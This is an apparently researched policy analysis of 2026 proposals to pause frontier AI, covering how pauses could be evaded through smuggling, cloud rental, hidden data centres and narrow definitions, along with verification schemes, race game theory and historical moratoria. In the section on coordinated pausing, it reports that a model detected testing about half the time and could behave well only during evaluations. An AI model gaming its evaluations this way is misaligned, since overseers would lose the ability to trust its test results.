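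Rented compute is the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents, too wide to be much use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests that the top of that range is unlikely. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud access and got a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need for their known work and got 2.8 million, but admitted that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. The obvious remedy is to make cloud companies identify their customers. ChinaTalk argues that without such a rule, the American government cannot know how China is using this compute.

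Smuggled and rented chips help developers outside the pause, but a company's willingness to buy smuggled chips is poor evidence of how it would handle a dangerous model.

### Secret projects

Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Aditya Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that, from outside, a data centre training a model's successor looks exactly like one answering users' questions.

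Cheating at the frontier takes a lot of hardware, however. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because few other buildings of that size need so much cooling. Smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

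These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They also warn that the 10,000 figure rests on one study of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach the three levels used in the proposals, assuming that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40% of that capacity.

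| Training compute | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A site too small for a satellite to recognise could break the strictest limit within a month, but breaking the loosest limit within a year would take a cluster that is very hard to hide. Breaking a low limit also doesn't put anyone at the frontier. On Fithian's figures, a secret site with 10,000 chips like Astra's would need 40 to 60 months to repeat Astra's training run.

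Efficiency gains quickly shorten the time needed. After two years of threefold progress, the same site would need about four and a half to seven months. So the longer a pause leaves algorithmic research unrestricted, the more practical secret projects become.

This route favours less careful developers. A company would have to be willing to deceive everyone about a dangerous activity, and at this scale it would probably need a government's help. It would also have trouble hiring outside safety researchers or publishing its failures.

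### What a company says it has paused

When a pause is voluntary, the company decides what counts as one. Anthropic openly continued smaller-scale research during its November delay. Staff can use those weeks to test methods and prepare data, so the eventual model may arrive less than six weeks late, and outsiders can't easily measure the actual delay.

A company that adopts a narrowly defined pause can also get much of the credit for stopping while losing little revenue. In *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), analysts said companies could keep serving customers with existing models while training stopped. One of them, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown in growth.

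Companies could get round even a legally defined pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule requiring companies to use all their compute to answer outside customers' requests. A company could generate large amounts of training data before the rule took effect and use it afterwards. Under a looser rule that allowed some training, it could have a "customer" generate the data and send it back. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use.

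Any company can define its pause narrowly, but a careless company loses the least by doing so. If the law sets one definition for everyone, a careful company doesn't fall behind just because it interpreted "pause" more broadly.

### Compute overhang

Karnofsky and Belrose worried that a pause would create a compute overhang. New chips, better algorithms and extra data would accumulate during the pause, and the first training run afterwards could use them all.

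Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute available for a single training run grew at that rate during a one-year pause, and algorithms improved threefold, the first run afterwards could have 7.5 times the effective compute of the last run before the pause. After a two-year pause at the same rates, the factor would be about 56.

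Without a pause, developers would have made the same gains gradually. The overhang therefore cancels some of the delay the pause created, though it doesn't put developers ahead of where they would otherwise have been. It could do further harm by letting them skip the intermediate models, whose failures might have warned people about the next ones.

The calculation probably overstates how much would accumulate during a pause. Companies that cannot train new models have less reason to buy training chips, and researchers learn less without large runs to test their ideas. A reader of a post on overhang by the research group AI Impacts made the opposite point, that compute would keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI paused.

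Supporters of a broader pause reply that a pause should cover hardware too. If the stock of chips suitable for training stops growing, the one-year factor falls from 7.5 to three, and a halt to algorithmic research would remove most of the rest. The AI Futures Project, which calls idle compute "dry tinder", thinks the problem is worse for a long international agreement than for a short domestic pause, because more idle compute builds up.

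A partial pause creates less of a compute overhang than a full one, because developers outside the pause can buy the chips that the pausing companies no longer want. This makes a sudden jump in capabilities less likely when the pause ends, but it helps rivals catch up. Any remaining overhang favours the developer that restarts first with the fewest checks.

### Inspections and chip controls

The AI Futures Project proposes that American companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Auditors working inside the companies would check this. Safety research is difficult to tell from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the results of their safety work and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to build better models would then be paying for research that its competitors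 could use.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's laboratories. The inspectors would read internal messages, code and records of chip use, question employees, and walk around the data centres. They could check post-training as well as pretraining, and limit how long AI agents do research unsupervised. One objection is that this would expose trade secrets, but Choussat and Khoja answer that states can already steal most of them.

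They think human inspectors would be enough to begin with, but the AI Futures Project disagrees about international agreements. It trusts auditors to detect violations by a company, which is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centre, but wants stronger checks built into the hardware to detect violations by a government. This disagreement matters less for a partial pause within one country, where auditors alone may be enough, though they could not check a laboratory abroad whose government refused to let them in.

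Inspectors can only inspect sites they know about, so chip controls have to provide a list of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

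Chips already sold are the weak point in enforcing a partial pause. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but the facilities it has identified hold only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of the remainder, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which may stop a tracking system before technical limits do.

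### Chips that run models but cannot practically train them

In early October more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", enforced through the chips themselves. Three of them describe it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Governments would stop production of chips that can train frontier models but allow inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently. The new chips would replace the old ones over time. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

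An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training requires but running a finished model does not. One version has an approved model's weights built into its circuits, so it can run only that model. Such chips exist, but few people want them because a better model soon makes them obsolete. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

The plan would shrink the overhang as well as the loopholes. A country that left the agreement would have plenty of chips for running models but would need to rebuild its supply of chips for training. Companies could keep selling AI during the pause, which makes it easier to bear than a pause that shuts data centres down.

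But the new chips take time to build, and until then governments would have to find nearly all the old ones and make sure nobody was training on them. Fithian concedes that the tools for checking this are still being developed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that no known demonstration has met the standard its author considers necessary. The researchers also warn that today's frontier developers could become privileged monopolists, since nobody could train a competitor to their models.

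Inference-only chips would not stop every kind of improvement either. Users could have an existing model reason for longer or connect it to better tools. The chips could also produce training data in Somala's loop, which anyone with hidden training chips could then use.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause and will do so if they can verify each other's compliance. One of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, but the ten-year version needs both countries. The plan would address the problems of a partial pause mainly by getting more countries to take part.

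### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, drafted an agreement meant to block every way around a pause. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By the table's arithmetic, 16 of those chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

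The agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Inspectors would confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and members could disrupt a project that came close to building superintelligence.

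Scher and colleagues think this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They concede that advances in AI could weaken it, and that a different way of building AI might need so little compute that chip monitoring would miss it. Governments also lack the political will for it so far. It would mean giving up the American lead, exposing sensitive information and intrusively monitoring a whole profession, which are serious drawbacks for anyone who thinks catastrophe unlikely. The low training limit also makes enforcement harder, because a secret site with 1,000 H100s could exceed it within a month.

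### How much evasion a pause can bear

Suppose progress comes only from compute, which grows 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms, which improve threefold. On a log scale, algorithms account for about 55% of the combined 7.5-fold gain. If a pause froze compute but not algorithms, developers would continue at about 55% of their former pace. The true figure could be lower, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, or higher if AI systems do more of the research. Such a pause would still slow the fastest developer considerably.

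Developers under a leaky pause also lose less of their lead, because they keep making progress. Over a year, a foreign rival working at full pace would gain about five and a half months on developers working at 55% of that pace, compared with 12 months on developers who stopped completely.

The danger is greater when only one side uses the loophole. If a careful American company stopped everything for a year while a domestic rival kept improving its algorithms, the rival would gain about six and a half months. Few American companies have ever led by that much, so even a little evasion of this kind can be enough to change who leads during a unilateral pause.

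A pause can tolerate more evasion by China. Ending all chip smuggling would add only about two months to the American lead, so a pause that would be safe without smuggling would usually need to be only somewhat shorter if smuggling continued. Small secret sites matter little in the first year or two because they are far from able to repeat a frontier training run. They matter much more if the pause lasts for years and research on algorithms continues.

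## Whether others would stop too

Most of the estimates so far assume that rivals keep working at full pace while the leader stops. If they stopped too, the leader would keep its lead even through a long pause. Game theorists have worked out when a self-interested rival might stop. In the second half of 2026, campaigners, companies and governments argued over whether anyone should stop first to see if others would follow.

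### A race in which nobody can stop

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

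A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when μ is 1. At that value, a team with no skill and no precautions would tie with the most skilled team taking every precaution.

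| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer, and in this case having fewer teams does too. The race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs, so this result doesn't mean that companies should hide their progress.

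The last column is probably the closest to frontier companies' situation, because they can test each other's released models. In that case the top team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.6 takes a 40% risk of disaster. If it pauses until it is ahead by only 0.3 and the race then resumes, the same team still leads but takes a 70% risk because its rival is closer. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its safety requirements if a competitor cuts corners could have a similar effect.

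No team in this model can choose to stop. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to a hated rival, which leaves out the main reason a government might have for stopping.

### When a rival would choose to stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, change both assumptions. Their preprint, which has not been through peer review, comes mainly from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two countries each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The result depends on four parameters:

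- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. If the winner builds superintelligence safely, the loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 it gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both countries. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be much larger than that.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how much chance affects who wins.

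A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A country that pauses has a safety level of 1. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A country that races against a pausing rival gets a boost equal to 0.15 of capability. If s is a country's own safety level and r is its rival's, its expected payoff is

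(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Suppose Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2. The leader wins 88% of the time if both countries make the same choice, 62% if it pauses alone and 97% if it races alone. If both race, a win is worth 0.85 − (0.15 × 2) = 0.55 and a loss is worth −0.15 × 2 = −0.30. The leader's payoff is therefore (0.88 × 0.55) − (0.12 × 0.30), or about 0.45. The same method gives the other payoffs, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

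| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Whatever the other side does, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing. So the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The laggard, whether it is the US or China, gets nothing if the leader wins safely, so it will accept some risk of catastrophe for a better chance of winning.

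With the other numbers unchanged, both countries race if C, the harm from a catastrophe, is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. The fourth outcome, "Trust", appears when the gap between the countries is smaller. If they are level and C is 4, each gets 0.5 when both pause and about −0.18 when both race. A country that pauses alone gets −0.31, while its racing rival gets 0.20. Each would therefore pause if it trusted the other to pause, but race if it expected the other to race.

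The most encouraging case for a unilateral pause is when the leader is ahead by 0.2 and C is between about 3.6 and 16. The laggard would then match the leader's choice to race or pause. The leader prefers to pause anyway, so both stop without a treaty.

The laggard joins the pause once C passes about 3.6. That threshold falls to about 2.2 if W drops from 1 to 0.7, or to about 1.6 if the uncertainty instead doubles to 0.2. *Against racing to AGI*, which shares an author with the preprint, gives a reason to expect a smaller prize, because it doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A smaller prize would modestly lower the expected benefit of racing, even against opponents who hold back.

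The model probably makes pauses look better than they would be in practice. When both countries pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but with no risk at all, whereas a real pause of a few months would not make every later system safe. Someone always builds superintelligence in the formulas, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is, not uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, as Roussel and colleagues describe it. They acknowledge that each country chooses only once, so the leader can't resume when it sees that its rival has not followed.

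Their model also assumes that both countries are equally careless when they race, which leaves out Herd's main worry. In the worked case, the leader's pause cuts the total chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, even though the laggard keeps racing, because the leader still wins 62% of the time. But if the formula is extended so that the laggard gains speed by taking greater risks, the leader's pause makes a catastrophe more likely once the laggard's own risk exceeds about 28%.

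### How governments see the danger

A government's choice depends on what it believes C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries recognised the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI. Eleven countries and the European Union later agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

These are signs of concern, but none shows that a government thinks losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good. A country can found an institute without giving up any of its lead. The list also includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

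*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. The paper adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the dangers in public. A race could therefore keep governments from learning how much they have to lose by racing.

### The dispute over stopping alone

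Companies have a similar problem. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. Even if all the companies agree that a slowdown would be safer, none wants to go first.

A promise to stop if everyone else does would avoid this problem, but people often confuse it with a promise to stop regardless. Scott Alexander makes fun of the confusion in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a pause that covers both America and China, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter would rather discuss whether China might refuse to sign or might cheat in secret, since those objections do apply to a mutual pause.

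Campaigners asked companies for the conditional promise in March 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already informally agreed to something like it in principle, so the protesters did not target his company. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new responsible scaling policy did not include an explicit commitment. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but very unlikely to succeed, and expected the protests mainly to raise awareness.

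Some people want the companies to stop whether or not anyone joins them. Alexander calls this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposes it in his essay *Against SURA*. As he defines it, companies that understand the danger must stop, their employees should quit, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress. The strategy he describes has no plan for what happens if others keep racing.

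Alexander still wants people to campaign for a global pause, but he thinks the campaign will probably fail and that much of humanity's chance of survival comes from scenarios in which it does. As a fallback for those scenarios, he wants frontier companies to have as many people as possible who take alignment seriously. That fallback is weaker if the most worried companies close their laboratories and the most worried staff resign. He puts the overall risk of catastrophe at about 25%, and thinks a very well-executed fallback would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it extraordinary to expect one side to solve alignment within a lead of six to 12 months.

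The two disagree about strategy because the riskier someone thinks the fallback is, the less a unilateral stop has to raise the chance of a global pause to be worthwhile. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, which would leave a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the fallback carries a 25% risk. The total risk is then 23%. If stopping alone raises the fallback's risk to 27%, it must also raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to about 18% to break even. If the fallback's risk is instead 90% and stopping alone raises it to 92%, the chance of a global pause has to rise only from 10% to about 12%.

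Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes depend on the fallback. He accepts that SURA would damage the fallback if everyone followed it completely, but doubts that this helps much in predicting the effect of the next person resigning or the next company slowing down. He can't tell whether a small move toward SURA would hurt the fallback, and he expects reasonable versions to help it. He also rejects the argument that building something that might kill everyone is acceptable because someone else would build it anyway.

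He thinks resigning and raising the alarm obviously works, and one case supports him. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said his post had reached well beyond the usual audience and that the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers had commented on it. But the attack on Hugging Face and popular anger about data centres were already drawing attention to AI. It is hard to say how much Coxon added, or whether a tenth such resignation would have a similar effect.

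Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, responded to Alexander by proposing a conditional unilateral pause. The company would move its frontier staff to safety research and products while it waited to see whether rivals followed. This removes a large part of Alexander's objection, because the company would stay in business and keep the people it would need for the fallback. It would still lose some of its lead, and a company only weeks ahead is less able to absorb that loss than a country is.

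Irving also disputes that it is simply easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do than to get them to pause alone. The year's events partly support him. Anthropic would not make an explicit conditional commitment in March, but in November it delayed a training run without waiting for anyone. A company that pauses alone can choose the length and scope, while one that promises to join a mutual pause has to accept a stop of unknown length. Everyone must also first agree on which developers count and how to check them.

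### Pausing when a model fails a test

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related research and notify the others, which would pause the same kind of work. They would study the problem, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or a law could get developers to comply.

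Under the scheme, one company's failed test would halt the whole industry, so a company wouldn't fall behind for finding a problem. Without the scheme, the company that tested most thoroughly would stop most often. But because rivals would have to stop too, they might dispute the result or press for easier tests. The tests must also work, and about half the time GPT-6 Astra could detect that it was being tested. A shared auditor would help with the disputes, but not with a model that uses such detection to behave well only during tests.

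### Amodei's three steps

Amodei presents pacing as something one company can begin. The first step in his September essay is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally.

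In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so he says it needs government support. The third step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as one is possible and can be verified. The steps need not happen strictly in order.

The plan asks Anthropic to give up very little of its lead before others move. The first step, admitting evaluators, may slow a company down or embarrass it, but does not stop a training run. That makes it easy for rivals to copy, and OpenAI soon promised to. The later step, in which companies must agree to go more slowly, is harder.

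By November, Amodei wanted legislation to accomplish much of this. The law would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and the regulator could lengthen the wait. He also wanted the United States to pursue cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

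Amodei still opposes a pause, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on what rivals do. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project would reverse the order of Amodei's plan. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" and look for ways to slow China down.

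This is a conditional unilateral pause by a country, and it answers the objection that people who support stopping alone have no plan if the race continues. Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary because making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough.

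Alexander noted in 2023 that a government can open talks without giving up any lead. Lifland accepts losing some lead by stopping first, because a country that has already stopped is harder to dismiss as bluffing. But that country also loses some bargaining power each month, and China would know this. If China expected the United States to resume after failed talks, it might sign to prevent that. It might equally prolong the talks and keep building. The plan would be more convincing if the United States published a deadline or stated how many months of lead it was prepared to lose.

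Lifland's estimates also suggest that the voluntary steps so far have done little to test whether others would be willing to follow. He projects that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, if it covered every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. In his model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with research continuing, pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

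These are medians from very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, Anthropic's delay was too small to give anyone the lead, but also too small to persuade a sceptical rival that the company would make a serious sacrifice.

### Washington, Beijing and the other companies

The heads of the other American developers quickly agreed with Amodei in September. Altman said that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan and that Musk mentioned no specific policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says that Hassabis was supportive too.

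Trump rejected a pause. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which is close to the claim that W equals 1 in the Leuven model. ChinaTalk reports that he called the whole thing a conspiracy. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, also objected. The podcast's guests then discussed whether product liability law is already enough and how much an 18-month pause would set back cures for cancer.

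The response from China was also negative. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". He also says that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", but that attribution is unconfirmed. Zhipu and Moonshot kept developing new models.

The newspaper's complaint is partly self-serving, but it has some basis in Amodei's plan. He wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps it short of chips. There are good reasons for those controls if a longer American lead makes a slowdown possible. But an offer to slow down together looks less generous to Beijing when the United States intends to stay ahead throughout.

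Mowshowitz thinks Amodei gives the Chinese threat too much weight. He believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in the ability to push the frontier forward independently, and that the United States has ways to manage the risk. If he is right, an American slowdown could do some good even if China never joined.

The US and Chinese governments have moved a little toward cooperating on AI. Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline would give the two countries a way to begin talks after another accident like July's, though it commits neither to slow down. An accident could also change their beliefs about how harmful losing control would be, and do so faster than a company's example would.

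### Whether a pause spreads concern or polarises opinion

Herd's view of a partial pause depended on whether concern about AI would spread or opinion would polarise, as it has over climate change. If a pause became associated with one political side, people on the other side might dismiss the danger because of who was warning them.

Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, a view that has so far crossed party lines. Roussel and colleagues cite 2025 polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. About 60% supported a six-month pause.

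They present these figures, along with earlier polls, as evidence of rising concern. In 2023 a YouGov poll found that 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans saw risks to humanity. But the polls measured different things, so the percentages don't show a trend. The institute is also a campaigning organization, and people can tell a pollster that AI should be safe without giving anything up. Large majorities have worried about climate change and nuclear war without ending fossil fuel production or abolishing nuclear weapons.

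In 2026, Senator Sanders, the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson and the podcaster Joe Rogan ended up on the same side after the attack on Hugging Face, according to ChinaTalk. Sun said that many people on the left had previously distrusted AI safety researchers because they saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. She gave Sanders much of the credit for convincing them that the risk was real and not a marketing tactic.

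This coalition might not survive an actual pause. Some of its members mainly dislike data centres or fear for jobs, and they may want different rules from people who fear losing control of AI. Trump has rejected a slowdown while Democrats in Congress want a bill, so voters could still divide by party once there is a specific law.

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that moratoria backfire. A pause would give everyone who loses money from it a reason to organise against it. If no disaster followed, opponents could say the warnings had been false, even though the pause might have prevented one. A short moratorium that expired without visible results would also make the next one harder to pass. These dangers seem greater for a national law than for a single company's pause, because a law imposes costs on people who never agreed with the reasons for it.

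The movement for a pause is also small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that the March protest drew a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. The group condemned the attack.

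People who work on AI quickly condemned it too, but many outsiders online were delighted. Evidently, more people are angry at AI executives than are interested in the details of a pause. Politicians may find it easier to punish the companies than to negotiate with China, and some punishments would not slow frontier training.

American public opinion can help pass a law that binds Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX together, which would solve most of the problem of a less careful American company taking the lead. It has much less influence on DeepSeek or Moonshot. To affect those companies, the concern that Herd hoped would spread would have to reach Chinese officials and researchers, and polls of Americans don't measure whether it has.

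## What earlier pauses did to who was ahead

Scientists and governments have halted work before while others were free to continue. The best-known cases are in genetics, nuclear weapons, stem cells and virology, and AI companies added several more in 2026. The questions in each case are who stopped, who did not, and what happened to the lead and to safety. Researchers seem to have measured the effect on the lead properly only for stem cells, where American output fell well short for about two years and then largely recovered.

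### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked laboratories everywhere to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, their letter, covered experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into a form that bacteria could copy. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique the year before, so the leading researchers were asking for a pause in their own work.

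Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. It lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. American groups stayed ahead throughout, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech that year. But the pause was nearly global and covered a narrow set of experiments, so it is better evidence that a small scientific community can pause together than that a leader can safely pause while others continue.

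The uneven rules that followed the pause on recombinant DNA research did more than the pause itself to change who was ahead. In 1978 Genentech and a Harvard group under Walter Gilbert were both trying to make human insulin in bacteria. The NIH guidelines were strict about DNA taken from human cells but far looser about DNA that chemists had built from scratch. Genentech used synthetic DNA and succeeded in August. Gilbert's team had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contamination ruined it, as Stephen Hall recounts in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). Genentech's method had other advantages, so the rules explain only part of its win.

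The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the NIH and had Harvard and MIT suspend the riskier recombinant experiments from July 1976 to February 1977. Tom Maniatis, a Harvard biologist, moved to the California Institute of Technology, where he helped build the first library of human genes. Belrose predicted departures like this for AI, but Maniatis went to another American university with much the same safety rules. He later returned to Harvard, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the local pause evidently did no lasting damage.

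Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA work, and the NIH was relaxing its rules by the end of the 1970s. Containment may have worked, but most biologists came to believe the danger had been small from the start.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral pause in testing but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued. Both continued, with the United States exploding 35 devices in one Pacific series that spring and summer, and the Soviets resumed at the end of September. They had given up little by pausing, because a country that has just finished a series needs months to study the results anyway.

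Meanwhile experts from both sides had met in Geneva and worked out how a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviets did too. Apart from two Soviet tests in the first days of November, none of the three nuclear powers exploded a weapon for almost three years.

France, which had not agreed to stop nuclear testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. This made it a nuclear power, but it remained far behind the leaders. An outsider that starts far enough behind can use a pause to advance without threatening anyone's lead.

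The moratorium covered only nuclear tests. According to declassified US Department of Energy figures, the American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads at the end of 1958 to about 22,200 at the end of 1961. Scientists at Los Alamos also carried out 35 "hydronuclear" experiments, which Thorn and Westervelt describe in *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987). Each released less nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. The pause held back new designs but let both sides keep building the ones they had, much as a halt to AI training lets companies keep selling existing models.

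At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and on 1 September it exploded a device. By the Arms Control Association's count, it had carried out 59 tests by December, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, while the United States had carried out ten. A series like that takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have been preparing while still observing the moratorium. The United States began small underground tests within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962.

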